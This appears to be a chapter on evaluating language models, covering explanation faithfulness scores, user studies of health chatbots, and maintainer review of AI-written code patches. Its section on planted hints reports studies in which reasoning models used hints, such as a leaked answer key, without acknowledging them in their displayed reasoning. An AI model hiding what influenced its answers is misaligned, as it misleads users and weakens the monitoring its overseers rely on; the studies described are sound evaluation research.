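The 2020 paper also proposed two systems. Select & Forget picks its evidence, then blanks out all other sentences before answering. The second system keeps the baseline's design but adds a training penalty that ties the answer to the evidence. To find out which scores predict how useful a system is, the researchers recruited 40 people and divided them among four conditions: the baseline, the two new systems, and the reference answers with their reference evidence. Each person saw 25 questions with the answers and explanations from their condition, and judged whether each answer was correct.

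| | Baseline | Select & Forget | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-F1 (%) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| FARM(4) (%) | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| LOCA (%) | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Correct judgments by users, compared with baseline | – | +9.2% | +10.8% |
| Wrong answers that users accepted, compared with baseline | – | −9.3% | −6.4% |
| Users' overestimate of the system's accuracy | 2.9% | −6.4% | 0.9% |

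Schuff and colleagues found that ranking three systems by joint-F1 gave the reverse of ranking them by how well users told right answers from wrong ones. The baseline, for example, came first on joint-F1 and last on users' judgments. They conclude that F1 is not suited to measuring how well a system explains its answers and that their own scores predict user behaviour better.

The rankings are weak evidence for either conclusion. They must leave out the reference condition, which comes first on both joint-F1 and users' judgments and so would rule out an exact reversal. The remaining three systems can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated rankings will match or reverse one time in three. The paper compares ten measures of user behaviour with nineteen automatic scores, and 62 of the 190 pairs of rankings match or reverse, when about 63 would be expected by chance.

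Schuff and colleagues point out that every match involving their own scores is in the desirable direction, while every F1 score has at least one match that isn't. But several of the ten measures nearly duplicate one another, so there are far fewer than 190 independent comparisons. FARM(4) and LOCA don't reproduce the order of users' correct judgments either, since both rank Select & Forget first. The systems' joint-F1 scores were less than three points apart, each condition had only about ten people, and the paper reports no significance tests on the differences between systems.

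The Ghanzi example is better evidence than the rankings because one such output is enough to prove that an explanation can score 0.5 and still leave the user unable to check the answer. Finding out how often this happens, and whether it makes one system worse than another in use, requires a larger study.

In the larger 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues tested ten real systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones with 75 crowd workers, five per system. The workers rated how much each explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct (utility) and understand how the system had reached it (consistency). Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. However, joint-F1 had a moderate positive correlation with rated consistency, which doesn't fit the idea that it is inversely related to what users need.

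The artificial systems are informative because they separate the answer from the evidence. One gave random answers with the reference evidence. Its joint-F1 was 0.02, but workers rated its utility 5.4 out of 7 on average, presumably because good evidence lets people see that an answer is wrong. The same workers rated its consistency 2.1 on average. Another system gave the correct answers with random evidence, and its utility rating was only 2.4. A single score for "explanation quality" would hide this difference.

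LOCA scores did not always match users' judgments. S2G-large, a real system, came third for usability but had the lowest LOCA of the real systems the study ranked, 0.12. That score is hard to believe because the system's answer-F1 was 0.80 and its evidence-F1 was 0.88, and mostly correct answers should appear in mostly correct evidence. The study calculated LOCA by searching for the answer's text in the evidence, so a difference in formatting could have produced the low score. Checking this would require reading a few dozen of the system's outputs.

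Schuff and colleagues also invited free comments. One worker could see why the model had given its answer but added that "it doesn't provide any useful info in reality". Another noticed that the answer to a question about two players covered only one. None of the ratings measured how well an answer fits its question, and the researchers suggest adding a score for this.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

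A plausible explanation is useful if it makes people more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but harmful if it makes them accept every answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with questions from SQuAD, the reading test scored by word overlap.

The researchers first collected explanations from people. Forty participants answered questions and justified their answers by highlighting the passage or writing a reason. One researcher read the 82 written reasons and drafted a coding scheme, which the team developed into nine codes. The codes overlapped in use, so the team reduced them to four. Two raters then coded all 82 reasons, agreed on 86.6% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.71), and settled the other eleven by discussion.

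| Code | What the person wrote | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copied, paraphrased or pointed to the passage | 60 |
| Explanation | Clarified something confusing, or contrasted the answer with a tempting wrong one | 6 |
| Misunderstanding | Supported an incorrect answer | 9 |
| Poor | Gave an irrelevant or incomplete reason | 7 |

Nearly three-quarters of the reasons participants wrote only pointed to the text, and the other six explained something more. One of the six was about school fees for day pupils. The passage gave upper figures of £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders, and the participant explained that the larger number was for boarders. SQuAD answers always appear word for word in the passage, so there is little else to explain. People might write quite different reasons for a medical or legal answer.

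In the main experiment, 136 new participants each judged eight answers from BERT, an older language model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw highlights or written reasons from people, highlights calculated from BERT, reasons written by ChatGPT, the answer or a supporting sentence picked out from the passage, or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. Each explanation supported the answer beside it, even when the answer was wrong.

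Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers, but also 261 of the 544 wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how well they judged the answers. People with no explanation were right 79% of the time on one set of questions and 73% on the other. Groups shown highlights or reasons were right 68% to 81% of the time. Some groups had as few as 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

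People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they performed. They rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than those from integrated gradients, a method that calculates how much each input word contributed to the answer. Yet the group shown the integrated-gradients highlights made the highest share of correct judgments. Across all groups, participants who trusted the AI more tended to make worse judgments (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who gave higher helpfulness ratings (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to check a wrong answer when its explanation is convincing.

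Their design may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Half of the answers were wrong, so anyone who distrusted the AI was bound to do fairly well. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the trusting participants might have done better than the others. The correlation also can't show whether trust led to careless checking or careless readers were more trusting to begin with. However, the 2022 paper by Schuff and colleagues cites an experiment by Buçinca and others with a similar result, in which people preferred and trusted one of two decision-support systems more but performed significantly better with the other.

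The ChatGPT reasons show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The researchers gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and an answer, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct. ChatGPT had no access to BERT's workings, so its reasons could be faithful to them only by luck. Evaluators can also mistake plausibility for faithfulness when they judge highlights. Pafla and colleagues admit that they were pleased when a machine's highlights matched the words they would have marked and disappointed when they didn't, which they call explanation confirmation bias. A highlight on a word that no human would choose may still be faithful, and if it is, the evaluator can learn something about an error from it.

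Their results also suggest a confound in the 2020 study. Pafla's participants judged right answers correctly 95% of the time and wrong answers 52% of the time. At those rates, a system that gets ten more answers right per hundred will raise the accuracy of its users' judgments by about four percentage points, even if its explanations are no better. The four conditions in the 2020 study gave different answers to the 25 questions, so some of the difference in users' judgments may have come from the answers rather than the explanations. An evaluator can avoid this by showing every group the same answers, or by reporting acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

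### Removing the evidence

FARM is one version of a general test for faithfulness, in which the evaluator removes what the model cites and checks whether its answer changes. On the urgent-messages task, B wrongly flagged "Where do I send the emergency contact form?" as urgent. If B highlights the word "emergency", the evaluator can delete it and run the message again. If the label changes to "not urgent", the word mattered. If the label stays the same, B either didn't rely on the word or had enough other grounds for the label.

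Deleting text can have side effects. Select & Forget is designed to answer only from the sentences it selects, but 13.9% of its answers changed when researchers deleted up to four sentences it had marked as irrelevant. Those sentences had probably influenced how it encoded the others or which ones it selected. Deletion can also leave a message that no real person would send, and the model may respond to how odd it is.

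An evaluator can test individual steps of a model's displayed reasoning without altering any text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a model's reasoning off after each step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the same final answer as the original run. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that share when the step is added.

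In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of a point. The two remarks look equally important, but the first didn't change the probability of the final answer. The second led to the discovery of a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then gave the reasoning to other language models and asked them to identify the steps that mattered. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. A model trained to identify these steps did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right. The experiments used small Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so the figures may differ for larger models and other tasks.

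The study also found many solutions in which the written steps had little effect on the answer. In 61% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning switched on, the chance of reaching the correct answer was above 50% before the first step and stayed above 50% throughout. An evaluator who coded those steps by their apparent role would describe the text accurately, but would need the resampling test to support claims about which step led to the answer.

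### Planting a hint

In another test, the evaluator asks the model the same question twice, the second time adding a hint that favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. On the urgent-messages task, the hint could be a note above an urgent message saying "Reception has marked this as routine."

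*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this test to displayed reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Non-reasoning models may do worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often.

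Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key leaked in the question's metadata. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint suggested. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgment of the hint in the displayed reasoning in 69.7% of these runs. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

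The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of the claims about an earlier choice. The last figure may be too low, because any change to the prompt can make a model change its answer, sometimes to the suggested option by chance. These accidental switches could make up a larger share of the cases for claims about an earlier choice, which coincided with a switch in only about 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the unauthorised access hints. Subtracting the rate at which models switch without a hint would help to correct for this.

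A model's displayed reasoning can disclose more than its final answer. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, but the models were asked to select one option, and a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who sees only the final answer is likely to miss the hint's influence.

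These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three LLM judges for the cases the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. The third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the second method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the third, with 68.3%.

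The methods' results differed most on the professor's opinion. The search and panel together classed 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while Sonnet classed 53.9% as faithful. A model may write that a professor favours option C, work through the problem, and settle on C without saying that the professor's view influenced it. The search and panel count the mention, whereas Sonnet checks whether the answer depended on the professor's view, which is closer to the definition of faithfulness but harder to judge from a text. Young had no human labels and could only compare the judges with one another, so we can't tell from the papers which rate is closest to the truth.

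Newer models still use hints without disclosing them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They found that undisclosed use of simple hints exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 to 38 percentage points, but was close to the baseline for most models when the hint took some working out.

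Evaluators can plant a hint in a prompt to prove that a particular explanation left out something that affected the model's answer. Passing this test is weaker evidence that a model's explanations are complete, because the hints are conspicuous and come from a short list. A model that mentions a professor's opinion may still omit a subtler influence, such as the apologetic tone of a message.

### Predicting the next answer

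An explanation that correctly identifies what an answer depends on should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. B's explanation for missing the tablet message was that the sender asked for nothing. Anyone who believed this would predict that B would flag the message if the sender added "Please ring me today."

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. A predictor, who can be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor then gets the explanation as well and predicts again. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores the difference:

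simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict B's labels correctly for 70 of 100 changed messages without its reasons and for 82 with them, the gain is 0.12. The comparison is necessary because people can often guess a sensible answer without any explanation. A true explanation may produce no gain if it only repeats what everyone would have assumed.

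*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) traces this use of prediction to a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal. It also cites a 2019 demonstration that an unimportant change to the prompt could make a model give contradictory explanations. The test also suits human-computer interaction research, because the intended users can make the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and LLM judges as predictors.

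Two studies from 2026 reached different results on whether a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they do, using classification decisions about tabular data, where an explanation can name the column that mattered. *Would this change your answer?* looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. It tested explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, with five predictor models ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. Further training of the Qwen models produced explanations that helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate.

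*Would this change your answer?* suggests that the conflicting results may come from the difference in tasks. If so, explanations are least informative in the cases that matter most to an error analyst, which are usually mistakes on open-ended tasks. The urgent-messages task takes free text as input and outputs a simple label, so it falls between the two kinds of task, and neither result shows whether B's reasons are any good.

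### From a stated reason to a tested cause

An evaluator can draw some conclusions from selected evidence without an experiment. If the evidence doesn't contain or support the answer, users can't use it to check the answer, which is a fault in the output however the model reached that answer. The evaluator can code this fault as, for example, "answer missing from evidence" and count it like any other error. But calling the missing sentence a silent fact implies that the model used it, and the evaluator can support that claim only by deleting the sentence and rerunning the question.

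A model's written reason deserves about as much weight as the reader's own first guess, and both suggest what to test. The test already suggested for the reader's hypothesis also works for B's reason: the evaluator rewrites the twenty missed messages so that each one asks for help outright. As a control, the evaluator makes a second version of each original message, adding a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I have been a patient here since March." Suppose B now flags sixteen of the twenty messages with a request but only one of those with the neutral sentence. Then the lack of a request clearly affects B's labels, and its stated reason identified a real influence. The evaluator could then remove the requests from urgent messages that B caught, to see whether B starts to miss them.

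Even that result would cover only one reason. B might write "the sender does not ask for anything" beside every message it labels as routine, including messages that contain a request. To check for this, the evaluator has to read B's reasons for a sample of correct and incorrect labels, see whether each reason is true of its message, and test the common reasons separately.

An evaluator can count what displayed reasoning contains. If the reasoning for twelve of the twenty missed messages mentions the danger and then dismisses it because nobody asked for help, the developers have a place to start. This finding describes only the reasoning texts. To claim that the dismissal caused the misses, the evaluator would have to resample from just before and just after that step. Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention may also have affected the answers. According to the main judge in Young's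 study, the twelve models left out between 10% and 60% of the hints that had changed their answers.

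## What do interviews and observed sessions with users reveal?

Suppose a clinic's receptionists see model B's label beside each incoming message. When B marks an urgent message as routine, the mistake could do a lot of harm if the receptionists trust the label, but much less if they read every message anyway. B's outputs don't show which happens, so the evaluator has to watch the receptionists work, ask them about it, or examine a record of what they did.

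### Think-aloud sessions and interviews

In a think-aloud session, a user talks through a task while a researcher records their voice and screen and helps as little as possible. If the user goes quiet, a neutral prompt such as "What are you looking at now?" usually gets them talking again. The researcher then transcribes the recording, notes the user's actions beside the words, and codes the transcript much as they would code a set of errors.

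In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) observed 15 people looking for health information with a chatbot. The team and a physician wrote six scenarios, on problems such as insomnia, migraine and high blood pressure. Each participant received two, because a pilot had shown that two fitted into an hour without tiring people. The team built its own chat page on GPT-4o instead of sending participants to ChatGPT, so that the model and interface would stay the same throughout the study. It also chose participants who differed in age, gender, education and experience with chatbots. This is sensible for finding many kinds of difficulty, but a result such as "8 of 15 participants" from such a sample would be weak evidence of how common a difficulty is among the public.

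An observed session records user behaviour that the model's output doesn't show. A receptionist might see a patient's message labelled "routine", hesitate, open the patient's previous message and overrule the label. The evaluator would learn from her commentary whether she doubted the label or just recognised the patient's name.

Talking while working can also change how people work. It slows them down, and they may take more care than usual because they know somebody is watching. This matters especially for Ramesh and colleagues' study of how people monitor and direct their own thinking, because asking participants to comment on their thinking encourages them to monitor it. They may have questioned the chatbot's answers more than they would have at home. They were also imagining their symptoms, and someone pretending to have migraines can't check the advice against the memory of a real attack.

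In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics and opening questions but follows up on whatever the person raises. The transcript can cover goals, reasons and events outside any session. For example, a receptionist might explain that she ignores B's labels on Mondays because the weekend's messages bring too many false alarms, a habit nobody could infer from B's outputs.

However, people often describe their own behaviour inaccurately. The receptionist may say that she reads all the routine messages the same day, while the clinic's software shows that she opened 60 of the last 100. She may believe what she says, because the messages she remembers are the ones she opened. People asked what they usually do also tend to describe what they think they should do, so asking about a particular occasion ("Tell me about the last label you changed") reduces the problem.

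### Comment boxes, diaries and logs

An open-text question, such as "Why did you find the assistant unhelpful?", can reach hundreds of people at little cost. Their short written answers may mention problems the evaluator never thought to ask about. But many people skip the question, those who answer may have stronger feelings than the rest, and the evaluator can't ask them what they meant.

In a diary study, participants record each use of a system over days or weeks. Over four weeks, *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients who had an active health problem and expected several medical visits. One 21-year-old with a perforated eardrum had 13 visits and used eight different AI products, which a single observed session with one chatbot could not have recorded.

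The study also illustrates the main weakness of diary studies, which is that they lose participants. Of the 42 people recruited, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten more because their entries were too brief or had too little to do with their health. That left 25 people, 21 of them women, with an average age of 25. Participants who have stopped finding a chatbot useful have less to write about and less reason to continue, so the remaining diaries may make it look more useful than it is. Keeping a diary may also prompt people to use the chatbot more often.

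Conversation logs show how people use a model when no researcher has staged the session. The evaluator draws a sample, removes personal details, and reads each conversation in full, noting what the user left out, rephrased or ignored. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South. It sorts them by what the user wanted, separating general health information, questions about symptoms, and care for a known condition. It also counts users separately from conversations, which is useful because a few heavy users can dominate a sample.

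Interviewers can ask users about motives that someone reading a conversation log would have to guess. A log can end the same way whether the user got a good answer or gave up, and it doesn't show what the user did afterward, such as whether they went to a doctor.

### What raters said about their ratings

Interviews can also reveal problems with a numerical evaluation. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four rating methods at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, and collected spoken and written feedback on each. Four models, ranging from GPT-4 to one at the bottom of a public leaderboard, answered the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" using a paragraph from the institute's intranet. The team generated twenty answers per model and kept the best and worst, for a total of eight texts.

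Twenty people, five for each method, judged the texts for honesty and comprehensibility. The participants using three of the methods also judged the texts on narrower criteria, such as correctness and fluency. Everyone worked in a supervised room and could comment aloud or write in an optional box on each page. They were interviewed afterwards.

| Method | What the rater does | Average time | Estimated pay to compare eight texts |
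|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quality estimation | Rates each text on a five-point scale | 26 min | €69 |
| Agreement with a criterion | Answers yes, no or "I don't know" for each text | 33 min | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and worst of four texts | 38 min | €1,170 |
| A/B testing | Picks the better text in each of 28 pairs | 61 min | €2,297 |

The costs differ so much mainly because Popp and colleagues calculated that direct ratings would need 13 raters and the other methods between 153 and 187. These figures are rough because they are based on data from only five people per method. The costs include only the raters' pay, not the supervisor's time or the work of transcribing and coding interviews.

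GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral-7B last by all four methods, while the order of Llama-2-70B and Luminous Base varied by method. Different people used each method, so the variation may have come from the raters. Popp and colleagues say that the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models.

Participants' comments showed why some of the scores are hard to interpret. In the interviews, 45% of participants reported difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. They thought of honesty as a matter of emotion, or said they would need to know the author's intent. Participants also struggled to separate readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability, even with written definitions. Many were unsure at first whether to compare a text with the source paragraph or with the question, which one called the "triangle of comparison". If one rater gives a text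 2 for ignoring most of the paragraph and another gives it 4 for answering the question, the average of 3 reflects neither opinion.

Some people doing A/B testing said it was so repetitive that they skimmed the texts, so this method may have received the least careful reading even though it had the most comparisons. Scrolling back and forth on the page frustrated all five people giving direct ratings.

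Popp and colleagues conclude that all four methods produced valid results, because the human rankings correlated with how similar each text was in meaning to a reference answer. But they had used the same similarity score to pick each model's worst text, which built in part of that correlation. The honesty ratings also correlated with similarity, but many raters were unsure what honesty meant, so they may simply have marked down texts that looked bad in general.

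Participants often wrote in the comment box only after the supervisor reminded them that they could write down what they had just said. Their comments were mostly about the quality of the texts and how they had decided. They asked their questions about the task aloud, and some needed an answer before they could finish. The team recommends combining direct ratings with supervised spoken feedback. A supervisor who explains a criterion to a confused rater may influence the rating, so evaluators should record what the supervisor said.

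### When the best model alone is not the best with users

While Popp's participants judged finished texts, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens while people use a model. Crowd workers used four models that are now of historical interest: three versions of GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and a competitor, Jurassic-1 Jumbo. Their five tasks were chatting about a social situation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, summarising texts and writing metaphors. The researchers collected 1,015 interaction traces, which record each action a user takes and what was on the screen at the time.

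Lee and colleagues classify measures by whether they concern the final output or the process that led to it, whether they reflect the user's view or an outsider's, and whether they assess quality or preference. An ordinary benchmark covers only one of the eight combinations, the quality of the final output from an outsider's view. Process measures include the number of queries, the time taken and the amount of editing. Preference measures include enjoyment and willingness to use the system again.

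In the quiz, 342 people answered half their multiple-choice questions with help from a model and half without. The model received only what the user typed. People helped by TextDavinci got 69% right and used 1.8 queries per question, while those helped by Davinci got 48% right and used 2.7.

Within a subject, models sometimes ranked differently when people used them than when they answered alone. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate model alone, but people using it tied for the highest accuracy. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues say such cases were a minority. The quiz had only six questions on each subject, so a couple of unusual questions could have produced a reversal.

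In the crossword study, the models people preferred were not always the ones they performed best with. Each of 350 people worked on one of five puzzles for about half an hour. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on every puzzle, but its users got significantly more letters correct on only one, and on another they did worse. People using TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy of all, with 47% of letters correct against 55% with Davinci and 56% with Jumbo, yet they found their model easier and more enjoyable to use than those two groups found theirs. The accuracy differences among these three models were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help.

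In the metaphor task, which model required the least effort depended on how effort was measured. People edited TextDavinci's sentences the least, but they spent less time and made fewer queries with Davinci. In the social chats, users rated TextDavinci best on most criteria but were just as inclined to keep talking to Davinci, whose replies were more specific to what they had said. When a user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci asked for its name in all five samples.

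Free-text answers showed that people had learned how to use the models. One wrote that typing the start of a thought, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better than asking a question. Lee and colleagues confirmed this change in the logs. They sorted all the prompts with simple rules and found that the share phrased as questions fell over time for every model. A benchmark that sends each question once, in fixed wording, does not measure this learning.

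### Where medical advice was lost

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a much larger experiment with users to test whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues released the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, as a preprint in April 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

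The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

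| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
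| User chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model, and its odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high. Yet *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health call the information helpful. Both findings can be true, because people who get advice rarely learn what they would have decided without it.

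The table shows two drops in performance. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with users. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. For each transcript, they recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information, whether the whole conversation did, how accurate the model's suggestions were, and whether the user followed them.

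In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest other causes. The models also made mistakes. One based its answer on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

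The second loss was larger, at 34 percentage points or more. Users often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.3 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Reading 30 transcripts was enough to prove that these failures occur, but too few to estimate precisely how common they are, since 16 out of 30 is compatible with a true share from about 36% to 70%. The researchers measured the two losses by searching all the conversations for the names of conditions. Neither method could show why people dropped correct suggestions. People may have forgotten the suggestions, disbelieved them or not recognised their importance, and a think-aloud study with a few dozen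 participants could help distinguish these explanations.

One user wrote that they trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user's written explanation suggests that they held back information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted what they had left out. Someone who read only the transcript could easily have coded this as a failure to describe the symptoms.

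Neither benchmark scores nor simulated patients predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while people using it had an accuracy below 20%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to the human scores. The simulated patients' results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

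The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, so people may already have known the symptoms and needed less help from a model.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with members of the public using 2026 models. The closest study is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that enrolled 6,360 people and compared a language model with ordinary internet search. It ended in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

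*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, without users. On average, the models correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care 63.6% of the time in an exam-like format and 70.1% of the time with more natural messages. This suggests that an exam format can understate what a model knows. Bean and colleagues found that testing a model without users can also greatly overstate what users get from it.

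*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) focuses on the first loss. It argues that most tests start after someone has already put the patient's problem into clear words, which doctors do by taking a history. In an older study it cites, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper then tests whether current models ask the key questions before giving advice. Better questions could recover symptoms that a patient forgot to mention, but they would not by themselves make the patient remember or believe the model's advice.

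Google has also tested a chatbot with real patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians followed every conversation, and no conversation met the preset safety criteria for stopping it. In up to six conversations, a physician stepped in to correct or add something. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have without the chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a randomised trial run through Google's health app, compares two structured assistants with a minimally prompted chatbot, so it has no group that prepared for the visit without a language model.

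## Where do experts who reread scored outputs disagree with the score?

When the reader coded model B's errors, two of the twenty false alarms looked like urgent messages with the wrong reference label. Suppose a nurse reads both and agrees that they were urgent. B then has 82 hits, 18 false alarms and 20 misses, and its F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.81. If model A did not flag those two messages, they become misses for A, and its F1 falls to 0.79. In that case, two wrong labels in a thousand hid a two-point difference, and leading models on a popular benchmark are often no further apart.

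The wrong labels made B's score too low. A score can also be too high if an output passes an automatic check but isn't good enough for an expert. Software and research reports can go wrong in many more ways than a single label can, and an automatic check usually covers only some of them.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems reported in twelve open-source software projects. A model reads a problem report and the project's code, then writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the problem. An automated grader runs tests based on the human developers' original fix, and the patch succeeds if it passes them.

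In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to merge into the code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how many AI-written patches maintainers would merge. Four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated grader had passed 265 of these patches and failed 31. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had properly instructed the models to write any.

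Averaged over the five models, the share of problems solved was 34.9 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automated grader did. Part of that gap could come from the maintainers, who may have been strict or inconsistent and who reviewed the patches without the usual automatic checks. METR therefore included 47 patches that people had written for the same problems and that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of judgment.

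METR divides each model's merge rate by this human baseline of 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 50%. This correction reduces the average gap to 24.2 points. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or 54% after the correction. METR therefore concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

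The division assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let m be the share of passing AI patches they accept, s the share of good patches they accept, and f the share of bad patches they accept by mistake. The share of passing AI patches that are good is then

q = (m − f) / (s − f).

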